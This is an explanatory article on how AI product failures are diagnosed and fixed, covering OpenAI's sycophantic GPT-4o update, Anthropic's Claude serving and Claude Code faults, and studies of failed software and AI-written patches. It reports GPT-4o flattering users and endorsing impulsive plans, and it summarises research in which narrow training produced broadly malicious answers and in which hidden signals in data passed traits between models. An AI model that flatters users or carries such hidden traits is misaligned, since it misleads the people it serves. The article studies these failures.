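# Misdiagnosed failures and wrong fixes in AI product development

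## From a failure to a fix: the steps and the terms

An AI product can pass its maker's tests and still fail once the public uses it. For example, a chatbot might give false advice, a recommender system (software that picks which posts or videos a person sees) might fill a feed with abuse, or an automated system might refuse a benefit to someone who qualifies for it. The developers then decide what went wrong and change something. The change sometimes works, but it can also leave the cause in place or create a new failure, and the developers may not know which for weeks.

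OpenAI went through this in public in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. They were still working out the cause when they published their account on May 2.

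### The repair cycle

Engineers who run large online services had a routine for handling failures long before chatbots, though they divide it into steps differently. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps at Microsoft: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, adds testing and a written review. The combined cycle has seven steps.

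1. Detection: a monitor, an employee or a customer notices the behaviour and reports it. Google wants a report to give the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce it.
2. Triage: someone judges how serious the problem is and hands it to a team, which in a complicated product may turn out to be the wrong team.
3. Mitigation: the team limits the harm with a quick change. One common choice is a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the product.
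4. Diagnosis: the team looks for the cause, proposing explanations and trying to rule them out.
5. Repair: the team changes whatever produced the failure.
6. Testing: the team checks that the failure has gone and that nothing else has broken.
7. Follow-up: the team writes a postmortem (an account of what failed, why, and what will change) and watches for recurrence, the same kind of failure appearing again.

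In practice, teams often mitigate a failure while still diagnosing it, and they return to step four after a bad test result. The routine is less settled for AI products than for outages and break-ins. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) described recommendations on responding to AI misuse and malfunction as work that the US standards agency NIST still planned to do.

Suppose a furniture shop gives store credit for returns within 30 days, and cash refunds only for faulty goods. Its support chatbot promises customers a full refund on anything within 90 days. That promise is the failure, meaning behaviour of a released product, as seen from outside, that harms or disappoints people. Two conditions led to it. The developers trained the chatbot on old transcripts, from years when the shop gave everyone refunds within 90 days. They then rewarded it for replies that customers rated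 highly, and customers like being told they will get their money back.

Each of these conditions is a cause, meaning that without it the failure would not have happened or would have been rarer. Blaming customers for asking unclear questions would be a misdiagnosis. Blaming only the transcripts would be one too, because the ratings would keep pushing the chatbot towards generous answers. Switching the chatbot off for refund questions and passing them to staff would be a mitigation, a change that limits harm without being meant to remove a cause. New transcripts and a different reward would be a repair, a fix aimed at the cause. The word "fix" covers all of these changes, including the ones that fail.

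### Acting before anyone knows the cause

In a major outage, Google tells its engineers to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the cause. It compares them to novice pilots, who learn that flying the aeroplane comes before troubleshooting. *Generic mitigations*, a guide that the technical publisher O'Reilly produced with Google, explains that users suffer for as long as they can see the fault, and that nobody can do much to shorten the time it takes to understand it. A rollback needs far less understanding. The team has to know only that the trouble began with a recent change and that the earlier version was better, and OpenAI knew both within two days.

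A team can't roll back the refund chatbot to a good version if it has made its promises since launch. Even a quick measure requires some diagnosis. In O'Reilly's example, a new release causes errors on one server, and the team moves traffic away from it. Half an hour later, the next server gets the same release and the errors return. Google notes that engineers who put mitigation first can still take steps to preserve logs and other evidence for finding the cause later.

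When an update combines several changes, a successful rollback also can't show which change or combination caused the failure, only that something in the update did. OpenAI's update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

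### What developers can change

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a huge body of text and then, in OpenAI's description of ChatGPT, on good example responses from people or existing models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour.

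A team can change the model itself by changing the training data or the reward signal and training again, or by swapping in a different set of weights. It can change the parts around the model faster. These are the system prompt, the output filter (a separate check that blocks certain kinds of replies), and the serving software, which runs the model, stores the conversation and supplies default settings. Chen and colleagues found that filters at Microsoft both let harmful content through and blocked legitimate requests and answers.

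Recommender systems add a ranking formula. A simple made-up formula might score each post as the predicted chance of a click, plus three times the predicted chance of a share, minus ten times the predicted chance of a complaint. Changing the "three" to a "one" would reorder users' feeds without changing the models that make the predictions. Systems that make decisions about people usually have a decision threshold. Suppose a benefits office investigates every claim with a fraud score above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch more fraud and put more honest claimants under investigation, also without changing the model.

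Users cannot easily tell which part of an AI product has failed, and may suspect the model when the fault is elsewhere. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes weeks of complaints that its coding assistant had got worse. The company traced them to three changes outside the model: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept deleting the record of its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited the length of replies. Hardware faults can also look like model faults. Chen and colleagues mention faulty graphics processors that made a service produce gibberish.

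### How developers judge a change

Before release, developers run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. They may then run an A/B test, giving two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results probably comes from the change. But the comparison covers only what the developers measure, which at OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

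All of these are proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for what the developer wants. OpenAI wanted a useful assistant. Before the April release, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the new version based on the evaluations and the A/B test.

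### Four outcomes of a fix

A fix can remove the cause, hide the symptom, move the failure elsewhere or make the problem worse. Public records are a poor guide to which of these happened. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified reported responses to AI incidents, starting from 9,705 entries in three collections. They warn that their categories describe what the press reported, not whether a response reduced harm or prevented a recurrence.

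The refund chatbot can show all four. In the table, every figure is invented.

| Change to the constructed chatbot | Outcome | False promises per 1,000 refund chats | Valid refunds refused per 1,000 | Average customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Current transcripts, and a reward for matching the shop's policy | Removes the cause | 5 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Filter that blocks the words "full refund" | Hides the symptom | 75 | 10 | 4.2 |
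| System prompt line: never promise a refund | Moves the failure | 5 | 120 | 3.7 |
| More training on the top-rated chats | Deepens the problem | 140 | 10 | 4.5 |

The filter is a symptom patch. The chatbot now writes "you will get all your money back" instead of "full refund", so a team that searches its logs for "full refund" finds nothing and closes the case. The new line in the system prompt is an overcorrection, a fix that produces the opposite failure. The chatbot now tells customers with broken tables that they cannot have cash, even though they are owed it. The last row begins with a misdiagnosis. The team decides that the chatbot was trained on too few good conversations and trains it on the ones that customers rated best, which contain the most generous promises. This fix scores best of the four on customer rating, the proxy metric, and the real repair scores slightly worse than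 doing nothing.

Some of these outcomes have occurred in real products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company traced to a reward signal. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for anyone who wanted the goblins back. The instruction left the cause in the model's weights, but it was a reasonable stopgap, and OpenAI did not present it as anything more. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data.

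Anthropic made three changes that each moved a failure. Two were meant to shorten long waits and the third to reduce wordiness, but all three made the assistant worse at its work. Anthropic had tested the third change, a limit on reply length, internally for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the damage later through ablation, removing lines of the system prompt to see what each contributed, with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

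### Why diagnosis is harder than in ordinary software

When a conventional program fails, an engineer can usually make it fail again and then follow the code to the faulty line. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) contrasts this with AI systems, whose outputs are probabilistic, and especially with agents, which plan, call other software and act on the results over many steps. A chatbot may answer a question with a false refund promise on Monday and answer the same question correctly on Tuesday. It learned to make the promise from thousands of examples, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

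A failure may still come from an ordinary bug, and a team that assumes otherwise will miss it. Anthropic's deleted-reasoning fault was an ordinary bug, but it got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it, and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Another difficulty, which predates chatbots, is that one change to a model can affect any of its outputs. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on the models then running at Google to argue that machine learning creates kinds of technical debt that ordinary code does not. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in building software cause later. A model weighs all its inputs together, so when one input changes, training may shift the weights on all the others, and any output can change.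 Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

A correct repair can therefore do damage. If one team supplies a number that is consistently too high, and another team's model has learned to allow for the error, correcting the number makes that model worse. Sculley and colleagues also described correction cascades, in which developers handle a slightly different problem by training a second model to adjust the output of the first, then perhaps a third to adjust the output of the second. Eventually, improving any one of these models can make the whole system less accurate. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists this kind of entanglement among the technical debts of AI systems.

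In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The trained model gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers saw no similar effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, even though a developer reading only the code could not have told the two data sets apart.

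Researchers disagree about how common such side effects are. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and they conclude that developers can avoid it with proper training practice, such as stopping earlier. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough, based on experiments with a different model. A team that retrains a chatbot to fix one habit therefore has reason to test unrelated behaviour too, without assuming that it has changed.

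A model's outputs can also affect the data it later learns from. A recommender learns from clicks, and people can click only on what it showed them. Sculley and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop. They considered hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world, a harder problem. For example, one system may pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews, and a change to either alters the clicks that both learn from. In OpenAI's goblin case, the company had rewarded playful language only under one optional "Nerdy" personality, but model outputs mentioning the creatures ended up in later training data, and models without that personality began mentioning them too.

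Removing the visible signs from such data may not break the loop. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to prefer owls, had it generate only sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same base model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, but a company that trains its next model on text from its last one often builds both on the same base. For the refund chatbot, deleting every transcript that contains the word "refund" might leave some of the generosity behind.

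## How often fixes fail

No study appears to have measured the share of AI product fixes that fail or do harm. Popchanovska and colleagues classified reported responses to AI incidents but left what works to future research. The closest figures come from ordinary software, where researchers can compare a fix with later changes to the same code.

### Repairs to ordinary software

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs that appeared after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. These figures exclude bad fixes that no user ran into, so the true share is probably higher. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest of the common types to fix, and developers got 39% of those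 fixes wrong.

The developers and reviewers behind the incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes, but without the same figure for correct fixes, we can't tell how much unfamiliarity matters. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, also lists time pressure and narrow attention among the reasons. Developers focus on the reported bug and often don't check for the same fault elsewhere, and testers focus on showing that the fix works.

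The software researcher Capers Jones gives a lower estimate in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, where the US average for repairs that add a new defect is 7%. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes a passage in which Jones says the share has topped 20% in very complex and badly structured applications. The estimate leaves out repairs that don't work, which may explain part of the gap from Yin and colleagues. It is also less well supported. Developsense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* criticizes a 2002 presentation of Jones's averages for never making clear what "defect potentials", one of its main terms, meant.

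A bug fix can cause a regression, a bug that breaks something that used to work. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) linked 1,579 Linux regressions to the code changes that introduced or fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (3.9%) also introduced a new one. Those 60 changes connected 133 bugs in 100 overlapping chains. Bugs on a chain took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones, though hard bugs may lead to bad fixes as well as result from them. In 71% of the chains, the first bug was the hardest to fix.

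One of the chains began with a fix to how Linux set up a memory table for Intel graphics chips. The fix caused crashes. Developers stopped them by restricting the table to a valid range on two chipsets, but their new code could not detect the table's size on a third chipset. The fix for that caused another bug. Daniel Vetter, one of the developers, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The chain ended 290 days after the first report.

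Estimates of how often security fixes fail vary with the records researchers use. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) started from 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found 641 with an incomplete fix and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug, together about 3%. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 12% for incomplete fixes. That figure seems to come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects.

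The 3% is best read as a minimum, because it includes only the follow-up patches that someone recorded. Liu and colleagues warn that database entries link to the original patch for a flaw and leave out later corrections. They had to search 17 bug trackers and databases to collect 26 incomplete fixes in Linux. Most were found within 50 to 200 days, but one went unnoticed for 1,564 days. The developer had cleared the same variable twice and missed the one beside it, so the system could leak data. A count of recent fixes will miss failures like this that nobody has found yet.

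An incomplete fix can also look right to a reviewer. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux file-system flaw in which a number could grow too large. The first patch rejected any value above a maximum. But the program stored the value in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later.

### AI-written patches

AI models now write many software repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed changes that five AI coding agents had made to popular open-source projects. Of the 4,505 accepted changes that they could follow for 30 days, 4.5% needed a later fix for something the change had introduced. In a comparison over the same period, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents.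 The changes included new features as well as fixes. The agents dated from December 2024 to July 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

Their work also shows how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. They found that 22.9% of the agents' changes were followed by a fix that edited one of the same files. After human annotators and an AI judge checked whether each later fix corrected the earlier change, the rate fell to 4.5%.

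Measured success rates for patches depend heavily on how hard the fault is and how strictly someone checks the patch. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) covers small test programs. When an AI reviewer correctly identified a program as faulty, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. On the two most demanding sets of tests, the rate was 85.1%.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers much harder cases. The password manager company had one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model write patches for six newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Of the 6,080 patches it analysed, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

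1Password also varied what it told the models. When they had correct information about the vulnerability and the fix, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with 15% when they had wrong information about the cause or the fix. This is unusually direct evidence that a misdiagnosis leads to bad fixes, because the researchers introduced the misdiagnosis themselves. The low success rate even with correct information has more to do with 1Password's choice of vulnerabilities, whose fixes span several parts of a program. 1Password also acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back.

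A patch can pass the test that prompted it and still be wrong. In 41% of the runs in *P2Patch* (2026), the system produced a patch that blocked the known attack but let through a different attack on the same flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes an AI repair system that submitted 42 patches in a competition final. The organisers confirmed 31 of them as correct. These included 27 of the 28 patches for flaws the organisers had intended the systems to find, but only 4 of the 14 for other flaws.

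AI models also try to fix code that has nothing wrong with it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, AI reviewers wrongly rejected correct programs and proposed 406 edits to them. After these edits, 17.5% of the edited programs failed their tests or did not run. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) told two small models to find and fix bugs in the same program repeatedly, without tests or any memory of earlier versions. The models broke correct programs at least as often as they repaired faulty ones, and some runs alternated endlessly between a correct version and a faulty one. Both models were much weaker than the best available, and few developers would let even a good model work this way.

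*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examines AI models' failed attempts to repair regressions. Wrong diagnosis was also the most common reason for failure there, accounting for 44% of the failures analysed. In another 24%, the patch was wrong but the tests were too weak to catch it, and in 20% the model lacked information it needed for a correct fix.

### Changes and incidents at companies that run AI products

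Spotify's music app depends on recommender systems. According to the company's *What is a Product Experimentation?*, its teams run more than 10,000 experiments a year and roll back 42% of them after guardrail metrics, which track things a change should not damage, get worse. Bellato, Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Beyond Winning*, put the share of experiments that produce a winner at around 12%. The rollbacks show that changes developers thought worth testing often make something measurably worse, though 42% is not a failure rate for fixes, because most product experiments try out new ideas.

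Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's records of failures and engineers' responses to compare incidents in its generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in its other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Part of the reason is that the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. It was often users who noticed bad answers.

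The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. Microsoft does not disclose the real durations. The difference held for every mitigation type and severity level. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of diagnosis.

Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. The fixes counted here are mitigations, which engineers made against a deadline. They used improvised measures in 22.4% of incidents and rollbacks in 15.2%, and 19.7% of incidents ended without intervention. A rollback needs no new code, and if the team repaired the bug the following week, that repair would not appear in the 7.6%. The gap is therefore what one would expect from engineers who mitigate first, as Google advises, and is not evidence that they often chose the wrong fix. Some of the mitigations may still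 have been mistaken, but the number is unknown because Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the same failure returned.

### How small rates add up

Even a modest failure rate matters to a team that makes many fixes. If each fix has probability *p* of being faulty, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* fixes is faulty is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 15% of fixes are faulty, which is near the bottom of the range that Yin and colleagues found, the chance of at least one faulty fix in ten is 80%. At Jones's 7%, it is 52%.

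| Share of fixes that are faulty | At least one faulty in 5 fixes | In 10 fixes | In 20 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 52% | 77% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 24% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

Real fixes are not independent. Suppose that half of all teams get 5% of their fixes wrong and the other half get 25% wrong. The average is still 15%, but the probability of at least one faulty fix in ten is 40% for a team in the better half and 94% for one in the worse half. Across all teams it averages 67%, not the 80% that the formula gives. Bad fixes also require further fixes, as in the Linux chains, so a team that plans ten fixes may end up making twelve. The formula also leaves out changes that do harm only in combination, which OpenAI suspected had happened in its sycophantic update.

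### Why published cases cannot give a rate

A count based on well-known AI failures would probably overstate how often fixes fail, because journalists tend to cover a failure that returns after a fix, while a repair that works usually gets no coverage. Suppose companies make 1,000 fixes and 100 of them fail. If journalists write about 30 of the failed fixes and 9 of the 900 successful ones, a reader who collects every article will find that 30 of 39 fixes failed, or 77%, when the true rate is 10%.

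Errors also occur in the other direction, since a company may announce a fix that it never makes, or a symptom patch may hide a failure so well that nobody reports it again. Nobody knows the size of either error, so collecting more cases would not solve the problem. Incident databases are also limited because they count incidents, not fixes. Recalls of driverless cars leave a fuller public record, but only for one kind of product.

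To calculate a usable failure rate, researchers would need a list of all the fixes a company made in some period, whether or not they became news. They would then have to follow each fix for a set time and apply one definition of failure to all of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could do this for open-source code because anyone can read its full history. For most AI products, only the company has an equivalent record.

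## Establishing what failed

A company's own records matter most at the start of a repair, when the team may have only complaints. A complaint like "The chatbot has got worse" is too vague to act on, so the team has to find out what the product did, for which users and since when. It can do this in five steps.

1. Collect the raw reports, each with its prompt, answer and time.
2. Split them by date, product version, hardware and route, meaning the group of servers that handled the request.
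3. Set the groups against a log of every change, including changes that nobody expected to affect quality.
4. Reproduce the failure under the conditions that the affected users had.
5. Build a test that gives one result for a working system and another for a broken one.

Anthropic has described two investigations in enough detail to show where these steps are difficult. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. A later account of its coding assistant, Claude Code, covers March and April 2026. Outsiders can check some of the dates against public release notes, but they must rely on Anthropic's account of its internal tests.

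### Contradictory reports

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Some initial doubt was reasonable, because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Engineers also had limited evidence to examine, because Anthropic's privacy controls restrict their access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

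Three faults overlapped. They affected different models in the Claude family, which runs from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the large Opus.

| Fault | Period in 2025 | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From August 5; Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to the wrong servers and got worse answers |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
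| Faulty word selection | August 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the model's most likely next word |

The misrouted requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. One user could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed none.

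Taken together, the reports looked like random decline. Splitting them by service and date would have separated at least some of the faults. The stray characters came only from Anthropic's own service, on one type of chip, after August 25. Misrouting was rare on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic found the faults one at a time. In its first public notice, quoted by Willison, it attributed the trouble with Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28 to a single software rollout. On September 9 its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two more bugs, and three days later the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second. The first notice was correct about the fault it described, but a team that stopped investigating there would have left two other bugs unfixed. Something similar may have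 happened at OpenAI. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported no single large cause for a decline in the company's coding tool, but johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, describes a fault from that period that lasted until January 2026.

### Matching the reports to a log of changes

Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, because the change was routine. The log therefore has to include routine work as well as new models and features.

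A team can also blame the wrong change because its date matches the peak in complaints. Reversing the load-balancing change would probably have brought misrouting back down to about 0.8%, and the team might have mistaken the drop in complaints for a fix. But the routing error dated from August 5, before that change. A team therefore needs to look for the earliest affected request as well as the day complaints peaked.

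The log should record when each group of users received a change. In its 2026 account, Anthropic wrote that on April 7 it reversed an earlier reduction in Claude Code's reasoning setting. The *Changelog* shows that the setting rose that day for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or another company's cloud. Anthropic's notes for the releases of April 20 to 24 list the same change for Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who assumed the reversal reached everyone on April 7 could have mistaken Max subscribers' complaints from the following two weeks for signs of a different fault.

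Developers who build on another company's model often have no log of changes to it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect them. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) from each of 189 model services and recorded the model's token probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. They report replies from two companies, both of which declined to give details. The method can detect a change, but developers still have to find out whether the answers got worse.

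### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

The faulty word selection began with a repair. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The serving software then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software considers only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a combined threshold such as 0.99. Finding them takes time because the model and its list of probabilities are spread over many chips. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the *k* most probable tokens. It was meant to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter.

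In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. At that setting, the software should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, used more precise 32-bit numbers in some steps to save time. For example, probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so one step might treat two tokens as tied while another ranked the first one higher. When steps ranked the tokens differently, the most probable token could be dropped from the list.

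On August 26 Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. But approximate top-k had a separate fault. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Removing the workaround exposed users to this fault, which it had been hiding.

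The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, because the fault depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated a small piece of code that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Meanwhile, they rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they never reproduced the fault on that model.

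Anthropic's lasting fix was to switch to exact top-k, which finds the most probable tokens without the shortcut. The company had avoided exact top-k because it was slow, but found during the investigation that the delay was no longer prohibitive. The switch removed the faulty operation from the software, so nobody had to predict which batch sizes would trigger the fault or wait for the compiler's developers to correct it.

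The August diagnosis had covered one of two causes. Before removing the workaround, the team could have switched it off in a test and compared approximate with exact results across many batch sizes and configurations. If the test had included a combination that triggered the fault, a single missing token would have revealed it, without the team having to measure the quality of whole answers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

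The changes behind the 2026 complaints also began as responses to real problems. In February Anthropic set Claude Code to run Opus 4.6 at high effort, which makes the model reason for longer. Users complained that it sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens, which count towards their usage limits. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster for most tasks. Anthropic made medium effort the default on March 4.

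Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting easier to find, with startup notices and a selector. It also lists the return of "ultrathink", a keyword that requests high effort for one turn, as part of this response, although its release notes show that the keyword came back in the same release as the lower default. Changing the interface would have been a good fix if users had been unhappy only because they didn't know about the setting. But most people kept the lower default, and in April Anthropic restored the higher one.

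The second change concerned the computation needed to resume an old session. Anthropic temporarily stores a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that the next message takes less computation. After a long pause the copy is gone, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who left a 900,000-token session idle for an hour could use up a significant part of their usage limit on the next message.

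A change to Claude Code on March 26 was meant to save users' allowances by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The conversation still showed what the model had done but less and less of why, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made cached copies of the conversation useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner.

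The third change came with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The new model was wordier than the previous one, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (the model's requests to run other software) and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. It removed the limits four days later.

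Early explanations covered only part of this. Before the default changed back, Cherny (bcherny) replied on Hacker News to a user's detailed analysis of the decline. Cherny named two changes, medium effort and a new mode in which the model decides how long to reason, but did not mention the caching bug. Cherny also identified a likely flaw in the user's evidence. Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so stored transcripts could lack it even when the model had reasoned as before.

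InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing code towards editing first. This finding is more useful than a complaint that "it got worse", because a team can count the same actions before and after each change.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users suspected Anthropic of trying to save computing power. The company says it never deliberately degrades its models. Medium effort does use less computing power, and no public information shows how much that influenced the decision. The caching bug would have needed a separate fix whatever the motive.

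### Reproducing the failure

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems users reported in 2026. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that always began with a new session could not trigger it. Two experiments also masked the bug. One ran only for staff and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions built for the public.

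A team's failure to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence that the user is wrong, unless the team has matched the user's software build, settings, active experiments and session history. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

Anthropic also tested whether AI code review could have caught the bug. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found it and Opus 4.6 did not. But the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic did not report how often Opus 4.7 flags correct code as faulty, a mistake AI reviewers have made in other tests.

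### Building a test that separates working from broken

Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model can write a faulty line of code, correct it and finish the task. An evaluation that scores only the finished work will miss an error that the user saw. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters and built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, since tests on a separate machine would not have passed through the faulty routing.

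Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, shows how to check a test before relying on it. Kaplan had an AI judge score two sets of answers from the same unmodified model. On average the scores should match, so a clear difference would point to a fault in the test. Kaplan then used versions of the model known to be worse to confirm that the test could detect damage. Kaplan also ran the model with a faster method that should not affect quality, which exposed two defects in Kaplan's own software.

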